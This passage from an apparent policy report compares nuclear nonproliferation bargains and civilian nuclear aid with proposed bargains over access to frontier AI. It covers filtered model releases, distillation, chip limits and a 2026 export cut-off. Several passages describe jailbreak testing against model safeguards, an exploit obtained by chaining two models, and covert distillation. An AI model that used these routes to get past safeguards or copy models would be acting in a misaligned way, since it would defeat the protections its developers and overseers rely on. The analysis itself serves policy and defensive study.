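The cabinet papers would be most useful for countries that had an active weapons programme, since ministers elsewhere may never have considered one. South Korea and Taiwan, which stopped their programmes under American pressure, are better tests than most of the treaty's members. The cases suggest that civilian help is enough to get states with little interest in weapons to sign, and that it gives suppliers something to withhold later. Where a state had a strong security motive for wanting weapons,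 help worked only alongside pressure or protection, and sometimes failed even then.

For AI, negotiators could get clearer evidence by making a trial offer to several possible entrants without threats. If those countries accepted only after Washington threatened their chip supply, the bargain would depend on coercion.

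## Whether civilian nuclear aid spread weapons

A supplier that offers civilian help in return for restraint may give away part of the technology it wants to contain. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, a US government study of international atomic control, recognised this danger in 1946, concluding that civilian nuclear energy and bombs needed largely the same industry. Eisenhower still launched the Atoms for Peace programme, partly because officials thought exports would give them influence over what other countries built.

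After Congress relaxed nuclear secrecy laws in 1954, the United States signed agreements with dozens of governments, supplied small research reactors and trained foreign scientists in its laboratories. The Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and France also exported nuclear technology. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from several countries published previously secret work, including chemical methods for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Governments signed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000.

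### From a reactor to a bomb

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is usually the hardest part of a weapons programme. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while bombs typically use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Enriching uranium to 4 percent takes well over half of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because most of the unwanted material has been removed by then. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than one would expect from those two percentages.

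Plutonium forms inside any reactor that runs on uranium. To use it in a weapon, engineers have to dissolve the highly radioactive used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen) are best suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, also produce plutonium usable in a bomb, but a country that imports their fuel and has no reprocessing plant can't extract the plutonium.

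Research reactors are smaller than power reactors and generate no electricity. Scientists use them for training, experiments and making medical isotopes, but some also produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Civilian aid also trains physicists and engineers whose skills carry over to weapons work. It can also give countries an excuse to buy sensitive equipment, since Article IV of the NPT protects peaceful enrichment and reprocessing.

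### CIRUS and the Indian test of 1974

In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later named CIRUS. India promised to use the reactor and its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Canada supplied half of the first load of uranium fuel, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the United States supplied the other half and the heavy water. The reactor started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. No international inspectors visited it, because the deal predated the IAEA and relied on India's promise.

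A reactor like CIRUS makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. If CIRUS ran at full power for two-thirds of the year, it would produce nine or ten kilograms annually, enough for at least one bomb. India made the later fuel loads itself. In the mid-1960s it opened a plant at Trombay to separate the plutonium, using chemistry that American scientists had published. Indian scientists had also trained in North America.

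In 1971, Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian supplies for a nuclear explosion. She replied that she saw no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974, over Canada's protests, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor (Disarming Conflict, *Canada, India, and changing the non-proliferation rules*, 2007).

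India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. The claim had some basis at the time, since Article V of the NPT offered members the benefits of such explosions. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which India ran until 2010.

The Carnegie Endowment's account overstates Canada's role when it calls the country "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". India itself built the separation plant and the device, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave it a powerful motive. Canadian and American help better explains how India got its plutonium so soon than why it wanted a bomb. Still, the help came before China's test, so India already had the means when its motive grew.

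### What the statistical studies found

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the 2,000 agreements to test whether India's experience was typical. He compared countries' civilian agreements with their later weapons activity and added short case studies of India and Pakistan. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He found this risk even with seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof. In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that countries with nuclear energy agreements were also more likely to pursue weapons.

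Four researchers challenged the 2009 article, and the journal published their responses with Fuhrmann's in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, published a book the same year, *Exporting the Bomb*, about a much narrower class of help. This "sensitive" assistance covers transfers of bomb designs or of technology for enrichment or reprocessing. In Gartzke and Kroenig's summary, Kroenig ties proliferation to these sensitive transfers, while Fuhrmann ties it to peaceful cooperation agreements. France's help with Israel's secret reactor and reprocessing plant in the late 1950s fits Kroenig's category well.

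*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied technical aid from the IAEA itself. The agency's technical cooperation programme provides equipment, training and expert advice, much of it for medicine, farming and water management. Brown and Kaplow describe it as the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states which received aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA, which also inspects for diversion of nuclear material, may therefore have helped some states acquire skills relevant to weapons.

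Nicholas Miller reached a different conclusion about power stations in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He examined each country in each year from 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, to 2000, and asked whether countries with power reactors were more likely to start a weapons programme the following year.

| Country's power reactors | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Starts implied by the percentages |
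|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

The answer depends on whether unfinished reactors count. If they do, the chance of starting a weapons programme more than doubles, but the comparison rests on about 15 programme starts. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, some of which accounted for wealth, industrial capacity, alliances and conflicts. None showed a clear link between nuclear energy programmes and the pursuit of weapons, and in seven the estimated link was negative. In one model with economic controls, having a reactor operating or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, but the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the same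 model, basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

The individual cases also weaken the idea that nuclear energy programmes commonly lead to weapons. By Miller's count, 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Only five others started an energy programme before a weapons programme, and of those, only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began.

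Once a country was trying to build a bomb, having a nuclear power programme made little difference to whether it succeeded. Four of the nine countries with a power programme succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without. But this result depends heavily on how North Korea is classified. If it counts as having had a power programme, because of the unfinished reactors under the Agreed Framework, the success rate rises to 50 percent for countries with a programme and falls to about 29 percent for those without.

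### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted as aid. Fuhrmann counted signed agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller counted only power reactors in operation or under construction, so research reactors such as CIRUS, the best-known case of civilian aid leading to a bomb, don't count as energy programmes in his analysis. Both could be right, since Miller accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA aid may raise the risk even if power stations do not.

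It is harder to establish whether the aid leads to weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek reactors and training. Sweden, for example, designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. Miller reduces this problem by measuring reactors a year before any weapons programme begins, but a government can plan much further ahead.

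Suppliers' choices about whom to help also complicate the evidence. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that strategic interests explain who received help much better than concern for nonproliferation does. If suppliers favoured partners with dangerous neighbours, those neighbours could explain both the aid and the partners' interest in weapons. Statistical controls for conflicts and alliances only partly account for this.

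Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation often hampers the growth of developing countries' weapons capacity. This could happen, for example, if foreign training helps a country's best scientists emigrate for jobs abroad.

Miller attributes his result to the closer scrutiny and costlier sanctions that energy programmes bring. He checked the claim about scrutiny against 60 declassified American intelligence assessments. Analysts underestimated weapons progress in 15 percent of assessments of countries with power reactors operating or under construction, and in 52 percent of assessments of countries with none. But they overestimated the progress of countries with reactors about half the time, so extra scrutiny produced more false alarms without many more correct assessments. In 1983 the CIA found no weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would depend heavily on a foreign reactor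 to build a bomb by the 1990s, but Iraq then pursued enrichment in secret.

Among states pursuing nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, those with power reactors were under American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for those without. States with reactors also had more to lose. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel.

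Sweden lost its route to a bomb in a similar way. By 1963 its officials had concluded that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper than the heavy-water design that suited plutonium production. The fuel came with American inspections, and Washington kept the price low to encourage that choice.

These restraints grew stronger over time. France built its bomb before the United States adopted a firm policy against new nuclear powers, and faced no sanctions. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived the sanctions when other interests took priority. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about weapons. Miller found no significant link between energy programmes and weapons when he looked only at the years after 1968, but most of the programmes in his data began before 1968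 or soon after, so the later period offers few cases.

A better test would examine cases where aid stopped for reasons unrelated to the recipient, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a change of government in the supplier country. If recipients that lost aid this way pursued weapons less often than similar recipients that kept it, the aid was probably a contributing cause. Researchers would also need to separate fuel-cycle help from reactors and training, since grouping them together is one source of the current dispute.

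### Limits on enrichment and reprocessing

The Indian test led suppliers to focus on the plants that make bomb material. During the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology and said they needed it for nuclear energy. In each case the United States blocked at least part of the sale or attached stronger safeguards.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and to require safeguards on what they exported. The United States went further that year and required inspections of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, a rule the group adopted in 1992. In 2011 the group added specific conditions for enrichment and reprocessing exports. For example, a buyer must be an NPT member in good standing, and suppliers should deliver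 enrichment equipment in a form the buyer cannot copy.

The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government enforces them through its own export laws. The United States has asked some customers to give up making nuclear fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes how the UAE agreed to this in 2009 and Taiwan did later. Supporters call this commitment the "Gold Standard". Miller advises against demanding it, because customers can buy from Russia instead and Washington would lose influence over them.

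Export limits have not confined enrichment and reprocessing to a few countries. Twenty-one countries have built such plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them also had energy programmes. These countries could build a bomb fairly quickly. A country with modest technical skills can build centrifuges on its own, and most countries that did so were not detected at the time. The strongest deterrent may now be the risk of military attack. The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, cites the war with Iran as evidence that enrichment can provoke a preventive attack.

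### Reactors and enrichment plants in AI

The nuclear record tentatively supports a rule for AI that the kind of help matters more than the amount. Kroenig traces the danger to help with making bomb material or the bomb itself, as do Brown and Kaplow, while Miller finds little danger in power stations, the largest and most expensive kind of civilian project. Fuhrmann's finding that research reactors and training also carried risk is a reason not to apply the rule too strictly.

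Hosted access to a model is most like a power reactor that runs on imported fuel, because the supplier can cut the recipient off. A large cluster of training chips is more like an enrichment plant, because the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work. Model weights are like uranium that someone else has already enriched, which spares the recipient the most expensive step. Teaching engineers to run very large training jobs is like training India's nuclear scientists, because the supplier can't take the knowledge back.

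Access to AI is least like a power reactor when the user can copy what it buys. A country can train its own model on another model's answers, but it can't use a reactor's electricity to build a second reactor. Threatening to cut off access may also be less effective for AI than for nuclear fuel. Only twelve countries make fuel rods for light-water reactors, and eleven of them belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whereas a country that loses an American AI service can already switch to Chinese models.

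AI researchers could test these comparisons more directly than historians can test the nuclear ones. They could give each of several similar engineering teams either hosted access, weights, chips or expert training, and measure how much time and computing power it saves them in building a model with a given level of ability. If hosted access saved nearly as much as weights, a supplier would have no good reason to treat it as the safer export.

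## What could be offered without handing over dangerous capability

A bargain is easier to defend if the supplier can give a real benefit while withholding the means to do harm. Whether the supplier can do this depends on the kind of benefit. In their 2025 report for GovAI, Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into three groups: the resources used to build AI, access to finished models, and the money AI earns.

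### Resources, access and money

Development resources include compute, skilled staff, data and knowledge of training methods. Compute is the most flexible, because a country can use it to train models, adapt existing ones or run applications. Several governments could buy machines together and share time on them, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or a donor could pay for cloud computing. Some engineers would want direct access to the hardware to build new kinds of model, while others would only need ready-made tools for building applications. Data can be cheaper to share. For example, the AI company Cohere has published training text in dozens of languages that most datasets cover poorly.

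Access to models also takes several forms. A country can use a finished application, such as a chat assistant or a tool for diagnosing crop diseases. It can also connect its own software to a hosted model or receive the weights. Suppliers could subsidize access, or they could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do.

Money is the most flexible benefit for the recipient. Governments could tax AI profits and raise foreign aid, or companies could pledge part of any very large profits. Dennis and colleagues also consider a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries, so that payments would grow with the industry. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader stops paying cash once the laggard has fallen too far behind to threaten it. Shares might ease this problem because a country that owned them would not depend on a new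 decision to pay each year, although the leader's government could still freeze them.

| Offer | Value to the recipient | What it reveals | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | High for skilled developers | Little, but the recipient can train its own models | Yes, at once | High while chips are scarce |
| Chips shipped abroad | High for several years | Little, but the recipient can train its own models | No, though it can refuse replacements | High, plus lost control |
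| Training for engineers | Grows slowly and depends on local jobs | Skills that carry over to frontier development | No | Low to moderate |
| Data | Useful for local languages and services | Usually little | No, once copied | Low for public data, high for company data |
| Training methods | Low without chips and staff | Trade secrets | No | A lost competitive advantage |
| Finished applications | High for one task | Very little | Yes | Low to moderate |
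| Hosted access to a general model | High for many tasks | Answers that a rival can train on | Yes, at once | Grows with use |
| Weights | Very high | Everything the model can do | No | Lost sales and lost control |
| Money or shares | High for any purpose | Nothing technical | Only future payments | The sum itself |

Dennis and colleagues consider it a drawback that most of these resources do little on their own. Data, for instance, is of limited use to a country without chips and engineers. But this dependence also protects a supplier worried about breakout, because the supplier can share data and teach skills fairly freely while it controls the chips. It loses that protection if the recipient can buy chips from someone else.

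### Five objections to sharing

The redundancy objection is that markets might spread AI's benefits without any special effort. Dennis and colleagues reply that cost still excludes many people. In early 2025, sending a million tokens (short pieces of text) to the advanced model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and receiving a million back cost about $18, or 17 percent of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. The same use of Anthropic's newer model Fable 5 costs $60 at its June 2026 launch prices. The abilities of older models may get cheaper every year while the best models remain too expensive for most people.

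Another objection is that governments and companies won't pay. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with things that are cheap or useful to the supplier, such as internet infrastructure, health applications and export loans. Those loans have been small so far. The US export bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy access to American AI. Aid on this scale might build trust, but it wouldn't persuade any country with a realistic chance of reaching the frontier to give up that chance.

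Sharing could also make the world more dangerous, because more people could misuse powerful systems or because more developers would compete and cut back on safety testing. Dennis and colleagues propose technical controls to reduce these risks. Suppliers could keep models on their own machines, limit how customers modify them, and check how customers use shared computers.

The fourth objection is that leading states will be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their security. Dennis and colleagues reply that sharing can win allies and customers, and that a supplier might leave out the capabilities most relevant to national security. They doubt that leaving these out would be easy and warn that what remained might be worth much less.

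Finally, a supplier could use the benefits to coerce recipients. It might impose new trade controls and then offer to lift them in exchange for concessions, or wait until a country depended on its models and threaten to cut them off. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design the schemes, and want suppliers to back their promises with some form of assurance. But they would also keep models on the supplier's machines to guard against misuse, and that makes coercion easier.

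### One model released in two forms

In the clearest attempt to separate benefit from danger, Anthropic released one model as two products on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters for risky subjects. Mythos 5 had some of those filters removed and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that the underlying model is the same. Later that month, the US government cut off foreign users' access to both.

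Anthropic built separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check requests to Fable 5 for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. A foreign ministry that used the service would therefore have to accept an American company holding a month of its questions and answers.

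Fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a switch, according to Anthropic's early figures. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter flags 5 percent of all sessions, including every malicious one. It would then flag 499 harmless or ambiguous sessions for each malicious one. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it thought a single serious misuse could be catastrophic.

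The effect on individual users also differs widely from the average. A tax office might hardly notice the filter, but a vaccine laboratory would have received the weaker model's answers almost every time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules, which cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85 percent in its tests. Users could then get help with laboratory results, symptoms, teaching and much clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

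The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that critics of Fable's filters should compare it with using the weaker Opus for everything, because Anthropic was never going to sell everyone Mythos. This is a good answer for an ordinary customer, who loses nothing by accepting a filtered model. But a state in a nonproliferation bargain would also be giving up the chance to train its own unfiltered model, and would want something in return.

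Published tests suggest the filters are hard to defeat, although Anthropic or testers it hired ran most of those tests. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many tasks, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such techniques completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

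The company released successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the filter sends nearly all of them to the older model. One outside firm tested these safeguards for about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions its testers did obtain a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw), but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. One company's filter can't cover what a user does with another company's model, and this is a bigger problem when the user is a government with several suppliers.

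Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around the model, so a supplier that handed over Fable's weights would also hand over Mythos. Separating models by their safeguards therefore works only for hosted access.

### Who gets the unfiltered version

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected users its most capable models through Project Glasswing, starting with Claude Mythos Preview for a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June, these users could move to Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to add more organisations in consultation with the US government. It also announced a programme that would remove the biological filters, but not the cyber filters, for a small number of biology researchers. OpenAI has likewise limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group.

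Vetting is necessary because a filter sees the request but not the person's reasons for making it. Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk uses, such as breaking into a network to test it, are part of a security professional's normal work but closely resemble a real attack.
- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
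- Benign uses include fixing known flaws and writing secure code.

In the high-risk category, whether the work is a legitimate test or a crime depends on who does it and with whose permission. At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked this category for everyone. It also blocked a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin.

A company can usually check whether an applicant is a real hospital. It is harder to predict what a foreign cyber agency will do with a powerful model, since the same agency may protect networks at home and attack them abroad. A bargain that promised vetted access would need rules about who can apply and who hears appeals. At present an American company decides who gets access, after consulting the US government. Governments outside the American alliance system would have little reason to consider access on those terms a reliable benefit, even if their hospitals and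 power companies needed it most.

Suppliers can also put the stronger model inside a narrower product. Anthropic sells a service called Claude Security, which scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The service runs on Mythos 5.1, but the customer has no direct access to the model. A supplier could offer a similar service to a member state's banks or electricity companies. This only partly separates the benefit from the dangerous capability, because a list of flaws in a widely used program could also guide an attack on others who use it.

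### Why the benefit and the danger overlap

An AI model finds a security flaw by reading code and working out how it could fail. Defenders need the same ability to repair the flaw as attackers need to exploit it. Anthropic cites the long-held view of security experts that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, but that depends on defenders repairing flaws before attackers exploit them. A country with few engineers may take months to install repairs, so it could gain less from such a model than a richer country and face more danger from it.

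Anthropic has since tried to draw a finer distinction. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, but not in compiled programs, the version that computers run. This should favour defenders, who usually have the source code of their own systems, over attackers, who often have only the compiled program. But it also blocks some honest researchers who study products whose source code is secret.

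Biology offers fewer lines of this kind. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why harmful work can look like ordinary research, and says sophisticated attackers know how to exploit the resemblance. It also believes AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. The filter therefore denies most users the application its supplier considers most valuable.

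One experiment shows how closely beneficial and dangerous capabilities can be connected. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The task was to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. Better predictions could help researchers develop treatments, but Anthropic warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The experiment covered only the simplest trait of a simple virus, so it is evidence of growing skill but does not show that the models can make a weapon.

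An independent trial could show how much of the benefit remains after filtering. Researchers could give hospitals, vaccine laboratories and power companies in several countries either a filtered or an unfiltered model for the same work and compare the results. A separate team would measure how much each version helped with closely supervised tasks that stand in for harmful ones. If the filtered version kept most of the benefit in medicine and security as well as in office work, a supplier could offer much more without raising the risk.

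### Narrower models and filtered training data

A supplier could avoid some of these problems by offering a model built for a single task. Dennis and colleagues favour applications for health care, farming and public services, because they raise fewer security concerns than general-purpose systems. A program that recognises crop disease in photographs is of little use to an attacker. But a narrow model is not necessarily safe, and one trained only on proteins may be more dangerous than a general assistant that is mediocre at biology.

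Recipients also get less from narrow models. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that leading general models now do as well as purpose-built systems in specialised fields while also handling everyday work. A government that accepted only narrow tools could miss benefits that nobody had thought to build a tool for. Egan still recommends that the United States support useful applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. This could help a bargain with countries that want AI mainly for practical services, but it would offer little to a government that wants independence or military strength.

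A more ambitious approach is for the developer to remove hazardous material from the training data, such as detailed papers on making pathogens more dangerous, so that the model never learns it. Unlike an external filter, this protection goes with the weights, so a recipient that copied the model would not find the knowledge in it.

This protection is limited because a recipient with the weights could train the model further on the deleted papers, or give it the papers to read while it worked. Deletion also works best against specific facts, but much of the danger comes from the ability to reason about new problems. In Anthropic's virus test, for example, the model did well at a task for which it had received no special training. Deleting enough biology to prevent such results would probably also ruin the model for medicine. Filtering the training data may therefore slow down an amateur who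 has the weights, but it is unlikely to stop a state with trained biologists and its own computers.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can use a model's answers, even harmless ones, to train a rival model at a fraction of the original training cost. A member of a bargain could use its promised access this way to prepare for breakout.

The Chinese company DeepSeek may have benefited from distillation. It released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan reports that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's answers or through informal conversations with people in Silicon Valley. The difference matters for policy because better filters would not have prevented the conversations.

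Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill its models. When a request looks like distillation, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. Distillation is hard to detect because any good answer about law, mathematics or programming can serve as training material, whereas a dangerous biology question may contain recognisable subject matter. The supplier therefore has to look for unusual numbers or patterns of requests. A national service with millions of users would produce so much legitimate traffic that a government could hide a collection effort in it more easily than a small company could.

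Suppliers could limit each account, sell finished applications instead of open-ended access, and require the recipient to report any large training project. Each measure makes the access less useful or more intrusive. Someone trying to copy the system can also train a model on the answers that the weaker model gives to flagged requests, so the filter reduces how much they can learn but doesn't eliminate it.

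Distillation can help a state reach an existing level of ability sooner, but a state that wants to overtake the leader still needs chips for its own large-scale training and experiments. Hosted access and chip controls therefore work better together than either does alone.

### Chips that both run and train models

A supplier cannot limit which subjects a shipment of chips is used for, and a fairly small shipment is enough for a forbidden training run. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need about two years to reach the training limit in their draft treaty, but 1,000 such chips need about 12 days. A country could ask for 1,000 chips to run public services, use them for that purpose almost all year, and still complete a forbidden training run in about two weeks.

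Suppliers can limit the number of chips they provide. Egan proposes that the United States give partners "subfrontier" amounts of computing while it and its closest allies keep the most advanced training for themselves. Such a limit weakens over time because training methods improve. By her figures, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, so after two years the same chips could produce a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. A supplier that only wants to stay ahead could tolerate this, since its own models would also improve. But a supplier that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading at all would have to lower the limit repeatedly, which would shrink the benefit it had promised recipients.

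A supplier can also keep control by having chips serve a foreign country while they remain in its own territory or under an operator it trusts. The supplier could then cut off access or inspect the machines, but the recipient would again depend on someone else. Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing, so a rule about location also needs a reliable operator or some way to monitor the computation.

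Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' computing jobs to check whether anyone is training a high-risk model. Large training runs often keep many linked chips busy for weeks, while a public service handles many separate requests. But some modern training consists largely of a model producing and grading its own answers, which can resemble ordinary use. The checks would be easier in a supplier's own cloud than in a foreign government's data centre.

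Controls built into future chips could extend monitoring to hardware the supplier no longer holds. Dennis and colleagues caution that such controls need much more research. They also recognise that outside monitoring could prevent recipients from using shared computers as they choose, which would defeat the purpose for countries that want technological independence. The run-only chips that researchers proposed in October 2026 would reduce the need for monitoring, but models running on them could still produce answers for distillation, so the supplier would still have to control training hardware elsewhere.

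### What a supplier can separate today

Suppliers can already offer narrow applications, internet infrastructure and ordinary hosted access with little transfer of dangerous capability. Hosted access carries little risk when used for office work, teaching, translation and most programming, as long as the supplier watches for distillation. Money is also safe in itself, but a recipient that can buy chips freely could spend it on a frontier programme. Data on local languages and public services raises few security concerns.

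Hosted access to advanced biology and cyber tools is only partly separable from dangerous capability, because it depends on vetting users and on filters that also block valuable work. Cloud computing is also only partly separable. A supplier can switch it off and inspect some uses, but may not recognise every forbidden training job. Training for engineers can focus on applications and maintenance, though some skills will carry over to frontier development. Narrow scientific models have to be judged separately for each subject.

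With current technology, a supplier cannot provide frontier weights, advanced training methods or large clusters of training chips under a recipient's sole control without also handing over dangerous capability. A supplier that offers them has to rely on the recipient's intentions or fear of punishment. They are also what a country would need most to remain independent after the supplier broke its promise. Except for money, data and infrastructure already delivered, the offers a supplier can make safely are mostly ones it can take back.

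## Whether a promise of access can be believed

A state that gives up frontier development gradually loses the ability to resume it. Its best researchers move abroad, its companies build their products on foreign models, and nobody pays for the data centres it would need for training. The supplier can then cut off access, raise the price or add conditions, and the recipient has little to threaten it with. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids it only while the lagging state can still compete in frontier development.

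Suppose access is worth 100 to a state whose best alternative is worth 60. The supplier can charge at most 40 when the state signs. If ten years of restraint reduce the value of that alternative to 20, the supplier can charge up to 80 before the state would rather leave. A government that expects this will want protection before it signs.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Before June, Washington had already begun to influence who could use the strongest American models. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Within weeks, according to ORF Middle East, the White House blocked its plan to raise the number to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament that his government had no direct access to Mythos and could not count on early access to later models. Anthropic then extended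 access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, but they had it for less than two weeks (Winter-Levy et al.).

Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, so foreign customers lost the advantage of the frontier models but could still use American AI.

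Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British companies had been testing Fable 5 and hospitals had been piloting it, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Few services can have depended on the model, because it had been on sale for only three days, but a similar cut-off ten years into a nonproliferation bargain would do far more damage.

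The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, the following week. French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", asked the United States not to keep advanced AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI, according to Newsday (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that the leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). By the end of the summit, the leaders had promised closer coordination on AI but were still discussing the scheme.

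On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain American organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government about restoring their access, although it no longer needed a licence to restore it.

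### The security reasons and the legal basis

The administration acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and the company's. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the method, but the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources.

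Anthropic objected that the method exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and warns that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It later tested eight models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and all of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

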